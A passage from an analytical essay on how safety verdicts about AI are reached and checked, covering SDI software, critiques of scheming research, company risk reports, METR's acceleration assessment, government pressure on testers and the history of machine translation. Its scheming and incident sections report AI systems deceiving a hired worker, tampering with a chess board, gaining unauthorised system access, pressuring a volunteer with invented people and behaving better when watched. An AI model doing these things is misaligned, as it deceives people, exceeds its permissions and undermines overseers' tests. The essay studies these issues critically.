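The closest older case of an official verdict on safety concerned software that nobody could test in real use. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and the Strategic Defense Initiative that followed depended on software to track thousands of warheads and decoys and aim weapons at them. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the subject in 1985. He argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such software, because its designers could not know how the enemy would attack and a battle would be over before anyone could repair a fault.

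The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress, came to a similar conclusion in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). It reasoned that large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable through years of daily use, as engineers found and corrected faults. A missile defence could not go through this process short of a nuclear war. Engineers could test its parts and simulate attacks, but the simulations would include only the tactics they had thought of. They would also have to keep changing the software as the Soviet Union changed its weapons, and every change could introduce new faults.

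OTA therefore saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. It gave no figure for the probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. The public version omitted three classified chapters on countermeasures and the system's ability to survive an attack.

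The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, disagreed with him and thought the software was feasible if designers divided the defence into loosely coordinated groups that could fight independently. A fault in one group would not disable the others, and tests of one would be evidence about the whole. Dividing the defence helps only if the groups fail independently. If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all run the same program, and there is a 10% chance that an unforeseen tactic defeats it, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

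Supporters also argued that a doubtful defence could be useful, because an attacker who wasn't sure of getting through might not attack. OTA's finding doesn't refute this. The finding is a strong reason not to give up nuclear deterrence and rely on the software instead, but a much weaker reason not to build a defence in addition to deterrence. How reliable the system had to be depended on how the government meant to use it.

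AI developers have one advantage over the missile engineers, since millions of people use their models every day and expose ordinary faults. But everyday use is weak evidence of how a model would behave in the rare situations where it could do great damage, and a developer has to decide whether to use a model internally before having even that evidence.

### Ape language and AI scheming

Some evidence about what models might do on their own comes from research on scheming, which is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and other AISI researchers compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

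A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs beginning "Give orange me give eat orange", had no grammar and was probably just a way of getting an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

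Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of research on scheming:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 claimed to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested hiring someone and had operated the website for the model.
- Many experiments lack a hypothesis or a proper control. In one study of sandbagging, the researchers told models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might simply be bad ones.
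- It is often unclear what would count as scheming. A model that has orders to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down may waver, as it might between two desserts it had instructions to recommend. Only the first story sounds menacing.
- Researchers describe the results in terms of human motives. One paper concludes that models "know" when someone is testing them, because they can pick out test transcripts from a mixed set. Another uses the word "pretending" 137 times.

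They accept some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games. They also think scheming is possible in principle and say the danger is a reason for better experiments.

A paper on an insider trading experiment presented its result as an existence proof, not as an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur. One clear case can be enough for a safety engineer to justify a precaution, but it can't establish the probability that a judgment of risk requires.

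In another reply, Summerfield and colleagues compare a model playing a role to an actor who plays a gangster without being one. But unlike an actor with a prop gun, an AI agent may have a working internet connection and could do real damage while playing a part. That damage would be no less harmful to its victims if the model had no intentions of its own. The comparison is more useful for predicting what a model will do, because behaviour that depends on a story may disappear when the story changes.

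In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rather than asking the vaguer question of whether a model schemes. Anti-scheming training reduced the share of o3's runs with covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also varied how strongly the model suspected it was being tested, and found that part of the improvement probably came from models behaving better when they thought someone was checking.

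The incidents of 2026 only partly resolve the complaint about contrived stories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. This is much better evidence than an anecdote, although a Claude model was checking Claude's conduct. However, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

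Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what Mythos 5 did in AISI's own tests that summer. The agent that invented people to put pressure on a volunteer was deceiving someone, but it seems to have been pursuing the task AISI had set. The case is therefore good evidence of harmful behaviour and weaker evidence of hidden goals. The remedy depends on this difference, because clearer limits might stop an overzealous agent but not one that is hiding its aims.

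### Companies' arguments that their models are safe

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised how they reported tests for dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that they published results, often strong ones, and declared the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company described its models as only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Another OpenAI system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, and the company had not said what score would indicate danger.

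He also thought weak elicitation led evaluators to underestimate what models could do. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research and later, after allowing for several attempts, at about 0.72. But he accepted that DeepMind's low hacking scores suggested safety, though the company had not said what score would have changed its mind.

The companies have a partial defence, because a model can do well on written questions and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. But if a high score doesn't indicate danger, they need other evidence that the model is safe, and Stein-Perlman found that the reports mostly didn't include it.

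Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out much more of the argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment.

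Splitting the argument into separate claims lets a critic attack them one at a time, but the wording still allows very different estimates. Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards contain it, the chance that it exists and the safeguards fail is 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4). A reader who takes the phrases to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5% (0.1 × 0.45).

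Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

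The reason for agreeing that a model is safe matters as much as the agreement. The argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with each more capable successor, while the argument that its training and safeguards work might carry over to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the facts behind it. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though its comments led to minor changes. Some examples that appear only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

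### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR had much better access for its next assessment, in which it tried to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. This matters for risk because a faster pace leaves less time to find and correct problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending in late October, studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

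METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The past year brought almost two years of progress at the old rate if the figure is 1.9, but only about five extra weeks if it is 1.1.

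When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was measurement error.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This is close to a doubling, but a reader who sees "twice as fast" and "because of AI" together may not notice that the doubling also reflects other causes.

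In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that was less definite. The company's central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it is as consistent with a factor of 1.3 as with 1.97, and the two would warrant different levels of concern.

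In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low. In its review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) originally found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of low risk. METR then updated that review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make.

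Outsiders cannot fully check the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

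When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not supply the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions. A company's agreement with an unwelcome finding is some evidence for it, but the finding of rapid acceleration was partly welcome to Anthropic, which has been calling for the industry to slow down.

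*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, set a standard that the assessment does not meet. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. In her view, outsiders should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions, which would also show them which evaluators are competent.

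In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress demand the full version. A government could also ask a state institute to read the redacted evidence and publish whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would protect the company's secrets and provide a second opinion, though the public would still have to trust the institute.

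### From capability to effects on society

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), question how quickly such progress will change the world. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they argue that people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will end in superintelligence.

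METR's estimate doesn't contradict them, because it covers well-specified tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work, so a doubling on well-specified tasks may mean much less improvement on open-ended ones.

Their argument seems strongest for benefits that depend on hospitals, schools or factories changing how they work. It is weaker for crime, because a hacker can adopt a new tool without an organisation's approval. It is weaker still for accidents involving AI agents, because the agents in AISI's tests reached real people within days, before any organisation had to adapt.

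Kapoor and his colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Repairing software or preparing hospitals for attacks lowers s₁ or H in the formula for every model at once, including open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Resilience is therefore useful even to an official who thinks they are wrong about the pace.

### When to act on an uncertain danger

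At some point an official has to decide whether to delay a release or require stronger safeguards while the probability of harm is still uncertain. Let p be that probability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, which is the harm that follows if the danger is real and nobody acts. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

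If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

An official can thus be right to act on a danger that will probably never materialise, and low probability alone is not a reason to ignore a danger. The rule also shows why vague wording is a problem. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the official should act if Anthropic's claims are read as meaning 4.5%, but not if they are read as meaning 0.8%.

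The rule assumes that the precaution would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold in the 20-to-1 case rises from about 5% to about 9%, and if it would prevent none, no probability of harm is high enough to justify it.

It also leaves out that the developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, which delays its product, while the public bears most of the loss from a miss. If the developer counts all of F but only a tenth of M, its threshold is 33%. At a probability of 10%, releasing the model would make sense for the developer, even though a government should hold it back.

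Besides acting or doing nothing, it is often possible to test further before deciding. Suppose the probability of harm is 5%, and the loss is 1 from a false alarm and 20 from a miss. The expected loss is 0.95 from acting at once and 1 from doing nothing. A test that detects 90% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of safe models would reduce it to about 0.2 (0.95 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 20), plus the cost of the test. When the first two options are this close, it is usually better to spend money on the test than on arguing about the probability of harm. This doesn't work if the harm could occur before the result arrives.

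False alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out of F. Officials who act whenever the probability reaches 5% will be wrong up to 19 times out of 20, and people may stop listening before the real danger comes. If M includes the end of humanity, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, so the rule no longer helps anyone choose among precautions.

Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule that does not require anyone to estimate p. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts, and would have to stop development if they could not. This puts the burden of proof on developers, who have the most information. But Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so applying their rule today would in practice mean stopping frontier development. Whether stopping is right depends on F and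 M, the same quantities an official would have to write down under the simpler rule.

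## Pressure from those who commission, pay and give access

An official weighing a false alarm against a missed danger needs an honest estimate of the danger. The people who can provide one usually depend on someone who would prefer a particular answer. Sometimes a letter or an order proves that this person interfered. More often, critics infer interference from a motive and convenient timing, which is weaker evidence because almost any conclusion suits someone.

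| Assessment | Who asked for it | Who paid | What else the assessors depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC | Defense Department, CIA and National Science Foundation | The same three | The agencies' own figures on cost; research grants, for some members |
| Lighthill | Science Research Council | The council | Very little, since he had a post at Cambridge |
| AISI | British government | British government | Models from American developers, and Washington's consent |
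| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Congress, through the department | Models from developers, and support from the White House |

The last column has changed most. ALPAC could obtain machine translations and Lighthill could read published papers without a company's permission. But today, nobody can properly test a closed model before release unless its developer agrees.

### ALPAC's three sponsors

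The National Academy of Sciences formed ALPAC in 1964 at the request of Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation. The committee was to advise the foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA on machine translation. All three were paying for research in the field and also paid for the review.

This arrangement could have pushed the committee in either direction. Officials who had spent millions on machine translation might have hoped to hear that the money was well spent, while those who had lost patience might have wanted a respectable reason to stop. The verdict was harsh, so if anyone pressed for a favourable one, they failed. It would have suited a sponsor who wanted to stop, but that alone is poor evidence that any sponsor asked for it.

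The sponsors influenced the assessment most clearly by choosing its question. They asked only about their own need for translations, so the committee left out commerce. A sponsor can shape a verdict this way without trying to influence the answer.

Some ALPAC members also had interests of their own. David Hays led research on computational linguistics at the RAND Corporation, and the committee recommended more money for that field. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had worked on machine translation before he became sceptical of it. But members like these provided much of the expertise that Michie later praised in the committee.

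### The steer that Lighthill received

The evidence of influence on Lighthill is much better because his letters survive at University College London. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill called his survey an "independent report" that might help other lay people on the council before they studied specialist advice. Agar found in the letters that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, about ten months before Lighthill finished. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes quite a strong steer about what the council expected him to find.

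The council had helped set up Michie's department at Edinburgh with a large grant, and by 1970 the department's leading scientists were quarrelling. Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, left that year. According to Bushell, the others disagreed over who should take on his administrative work and competed for computer time, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. Other departments with heavy teaching loads resented the publicity AI attracted. Bushell also cautiously suggests that the council was worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted.

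Lighthill could have heard about the quarrel from people with a stake in it. His list of informants includes Michael Swann, then the university's principal. In February 1972 Lighthill also wrote to Alan Cook, an Edinburgh professor who was about to move to Cambridge. Agar suspects that the impending move made Cook's briefing particularly frank.

In a letter ten years later, Lighthill told the council's new chairman that the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to carry on its main AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter is good evidence that he welcomed this result, but weaker evidence that he or the council intended it in 1972, because people often attribute a purpose to their past actions once they know how things turned out.

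It is also unclear whether the steer changed the verdict, because Lighthill had preferred practical research long before it. In 1966 he signed a minority report on the Culham fusion laboratory with Frank Jones, an industrialist who shared that preference. His willingness to disagree with a panel counts in favour of his independence. But anyone who knew his record could have guessed what he would think of research with no practical aim. A council that wanted a sceptical report could have got one by choosing him, though Agar's evidence doesn't settle whether it chose him for that reason.

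### The Mansfield Amendment

American researchers came under similar pressure from Congress. In late 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defence budget for fiscal year 1970. The amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A year later Congress relaxed the rule to allow research that the Secretary of Defense thought had a potential relationship to a military function.

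In the 1960s DARPA had given a few laboratories large grants and let them choose most of their own problems. After the amendment, its managers increasingly asked what the armed forces would get for the money, and when. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, was known for asking the same questions about every proposal, including how people currently did the job, who would care if the project succeeded, and what tests would show progress along the way.

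The law's effect on a particular project is hard to establish, because managers could often write a military justification for research they already wanted to fund, and DARPA had scientific reasons for its speech programme as well. The pressure probably harmed assessment by giving researchers more reason to promise military uses they could not be sure of. It probably also helped by giving DARPA more reason to demand checkable results, such as the error rate Newell's group wrote down in 1971.

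### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

AISI gets its budget from UK ministers and most of its closed models from American companies, so the US government can interrupt its work. In June 2026 the US imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the interruption did not last.

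In September Anthropic offered its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request the next day. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request.

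The 17 days seem to be the time between the two news stories. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the first story appeared, so AISI probably lacked access to at least one model for more than 17 days.

A senior American official told Politico that the administration made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received a new model, and because the developers were "American companies". The security argument has some force, because a model that finds flaws in common software endangers everyone who hasn't yet repaired them. But AISI's tests are also a way of finding flaws, and British networks use much of the same software. The official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, but AISI had been testing such models before release for years.

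Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on sale, AISI can presumably use it as any customer can, but with the filters on and too late to report a flaw before launch. A rule that Americans go first could often leave AISI with only this kind of access. The American review can last up to 30 days, and even AISI's standard tests need one to two weeks. If the review takes all 30 days and the company launches the next day, AISI has no time to test the model before release.

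A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal came two days after Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, but neither event proves why the White House changed its position.

The request and Anthropic's decision to withhold a model are well documented. There is no public evidence that AISI has altered a finding to keep its access, but an institute can feel this pressure without being threatened. Suppose it tests ten models a year and believes a harsh report on one of them has a 20% chance of ending its access for a year. It would then lose two later tests on average (0.2 × 10) by publishing the report. A conscientious official might soften the wording to protect those tests, for the sake of public safety.

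### The American centre and the White House

The pressure on CAISI comes from within its own government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account by the news website The Information. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said this was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

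The centre has had little stable leadership to resist such pressure. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The centre still published later work on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the instruction applied mainly to American models, the published record would make American companies look better even if every test was fair, because readers would learn only about the faults of foreign products. This would fit the centre's duty to promote American technology. But the instruction could also have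 had a security reason, since a detailed report on the strongest models could help attackers.

Cairncross was one of the two officials invited to help manage the American testers, and his office asked the companies to hold models back from the British testers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the office also declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The office therefore influences both who tests American models and what the public learns about the rules. It is not known whether the office has changed a verdict.

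*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes critics' fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others quoted in the story think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more funding, which suggests that not every company wants a weak tester, although a company might also prefer a federal tester it knows to a stricter regulator.

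The administration delayed the executive order of June 2026 and softened an earlier draft. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats this as further support for the view that technology executives have great influence over the White House. That may be right, but the analysis also describes agencies competing to lead the work, which could have caused at least some of the delay.

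### Why the institutes changed their names

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said that its work would not change and that the new name reflected its focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was concerned that the new remit left out bias in AI systems.

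The name change came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, so some suspected that ministers wanted to please the US government. This is plausible, but AISI had been testing whether models could help people with weapons and hacking since its first year, so the new name described much of its existing work fairly well.

The American change in June 2025 went further because it came with new duties. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Robertson, in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, reported that the renamed centre was to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. A tester with that goal has a reason to prefer some results to others.

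Trump's order of September 2026 justified the new name for AI with a claim about capability. As Giella quotes it, the order says that today's best systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. Trump later called people who kept the old term "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using it, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep using it, except for models at or near real superintelligence.

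The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a program that recommends films. Calling such a program "super intelligence" is hype, however capable the best models are.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That adviser, Kratsios, is one of the two officials Lutnick had asked to help manage CAISI. If the centre's staff concluded that most of the systems they test are not superintelligent in the usual sense, they would contradict one of their own managers.

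### Confidentiality, careers and ministers

Developers share unreleased models on condition that testers protect commercial secrets. Some secrecy is necessary, but readers usually can't tell whether a missing detail would have helped an attacker or a competitor, or embarrassed the developer. AISI's trends report and METR's assessment of Anthropic both have such gaps. The gaps don't show that the conclusions were wrong, but readers have to trust the people who decided what to leave out.

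Staff also move in both directions between the testers and the companies they test. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In the same year Rishi Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he said he would give the money to charity. These moves don't show that anyone changed a verdict to favour a company, and most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at companies that build them. But an evaluator who still owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work there soon, has a reason to judge its models leniently. Institutes could require staff to sell such shares and bar them from testing the models of recent or prospective employers.

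Ministers may want good news about the companies they deal with. AISI belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. On the day Kyle announced AISI's new name, the department also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A poor test result for Anthropic would then have embarrassed the minister AISI reports to. In the United States, Lutnick's boast that American AI "dominates" appeared in the announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, so many readers will have read it before they saw the evidence.

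### Remedies

A legal right to test models, like the EU AI Office's, would greatly reduce the fear of losing access, because a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. But such a right might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic offered it only to American organisations and a British law would probably cover only models offered in Britain. If Washington had used export controls, a company might have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. However, the September request seems to have had no legal force, and a British duty to provide models would have given the companies a good reason to refuse that request.

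A right to publish would have made more difference at CAISI. The law could require the centre to publish each verdict by a fixed date, with a security-cleared reviewer from outside the administration deciding which details to remove. Stopping publication would then require a change in the law. The older reviews reached the public, but slowly. ALPAC's sponsors and the academy took 15 months to release its report. Michie was already writing a response to Lighthill's survey before the council published it, and someone leaked him the first 35 pages of a paper that Flowers had submitted to the council.

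Testers can also announce their plans in advance, as CAISI did when it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. This makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. Suppose an institute tests 100 models, finds a serious flaw in 20, and withholds 10 of the 20 bad reports. Readers see 90 reports, 10 of them bad, and put the rate at 11% instead of 20%. If the institute had listed all 100 tests beforehand, readers would notice that ten reports were missing and could ask why. But a plan doesn't protect against a sponsor who picks a convenient question or a judge with known views, and those were the main ways a sponsor could have influenced ALPAC and Lighthill.

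Recorded dissent helps readers more than it helps the dissenters. The council printed four replies beside the survey in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, but basic AI research still lost its funding. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973, months after the council had received the verdict. Dissent can change a decision only if it reaches the sponsor beforehand. Flowers had planned to chair a small group that included Lighthill, Sutherland and Needham, but none of the members Agar names worked at Edinburgh, which had the most to lose. At CAISI, staff may not feel safe to disagree. The two former officials who described its new reporting arrangements to the Associated Press stayed anonymous to protect colleagues still there.

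Using more than one evaluator works only if they don't all need the same permission. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and two months later the White House asked companies to deny one of them access. Outsiders can test open-weight models without permission, so they can check official claims about many Chinese models more easily than claims about the leading American ones. For closed models, a second evaluator needs its own source of access, such as the EU's legal powers.

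Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another way to add evaluators. AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify those that met them. Britain would then depend less on one institute's relations with American developers. But if a developer can choose and pay its tester, a lenient firm will attract more business than a strict one. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and AISI could assign a firm to each model.

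### The case for voluntary cooperation

AISI's voluntary arrangement has produced results that a law might not have. AISI began testing within months of being founded, without waiting for Parliament, and developers have switched off filters for its tests. Even a law that forced a company to hand over a model couldn't easily make its engineers explain how to get the best performance from it. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic also went well beyond what most regulators would demand. The dispute of autumn 2026 ended in weeks, faster than Parliament could have passed a bill.

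Legal powers can also make cooperation worse. A company that fears a fine has reason to send lawyers to every meeting and disclose only what the law requires. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI attracts talented staff despite paying less than the companies do, and some of those people might not want to work for a regulator.

A voluntary arrangement works worst with the developers who have the most to hide, because a developer with an alarming result can decline the next test or keep the tester waiting until after the launch. Britain could keep most of the benefits of a voluntary arrangement by requiring a minimum, such as two weeks' access to any frontier model before its British launch, and leaving the rest to agreement. A developer that fell out with AISI could then withdraw its engineers' help, but it would still have to provide the model.

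## Checking old verdicts against what happened later

A sponsor can suppress a verdict or fall out with the people who gave it, but cannot control whether later events support it. The ALPAC report made more than one claim, so it should not be judged wrong as a whole because machines now translate well, or right as a whole because this took decades.

### Scoring each part separately

A fair check splits a verdict into up to four parts.

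- Finding about the present: It is right if later evidence about the same systems supports it. What newer systems can do is irrelevant.
- Short forecast, here up to five years: It is right if the event happened, or failed to happen, as the assessor predicted.
- Long forecast: The test is the same, but a forecast with no date can escape refutation for ever, so it deserves less credit when it comes true.
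- Recommendation: It is right if following it worked out better than the alternatives would have. Nobody can observe the alternatives, so this score is always the least certain.

Forecasts with probabilities need one more step. ALPAC wrote that nobody could guarantee machine translation would not arrive suddenly or quickly, but that this was "very unlikely". The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is

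(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "very unlikely" means 5%, ALPAC scores 0.0025, while someone who had given the event an even chance scores 0.25. If the breakthrough had come in 1968, ALPAC would have scored about 0.90. Even that would not have proved 5% too low, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

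### Machine translation after 1966

One of the four systems ALPAC sampled belonged to Computer Concepts, a company Peter Toma had set up after leaving the Georgetown project. The system left many Russian words untranslated and rendered mice as "meeth" and guinea pigs as "sea SVINKI". Hutchins identifies it as a probable forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970. The European Commission bought a version in 1976. Systran's output was rough, but many officials only needed to know what a document was about.

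A Canadian system called Météo did better by translating only weather bulletins. From 1977 it translated them from English into French, with few corrections. Forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases, so the builders could write rules for nearly everything in the bulletins.

In the late 1980s IBM researchers in Fred Jelinek's speech group tried a method that needed no grammar rules. They gave a computer millions of sentences from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, in English and French, and had it estimate how often each word corresponded to another. To translate a foreign sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

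P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e in English, and the second is the probability that f would be its translation. For example, ALPAC's systems translated one Russian word as "onion/bow". A dictionary gives both meanings but no way to choose between them. If "peas, onions" is 200 times as common in English text as "peas, bows", the first factor will make "onions" the choice in a list of vegetables.

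Google offered a free statistical translation system from 2006 and began replacing it in 2016 with neural networks, which learn to translate whole sentences from examples. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design they first tested on translation. Today's large language models use the same design and are among the best translation systems.

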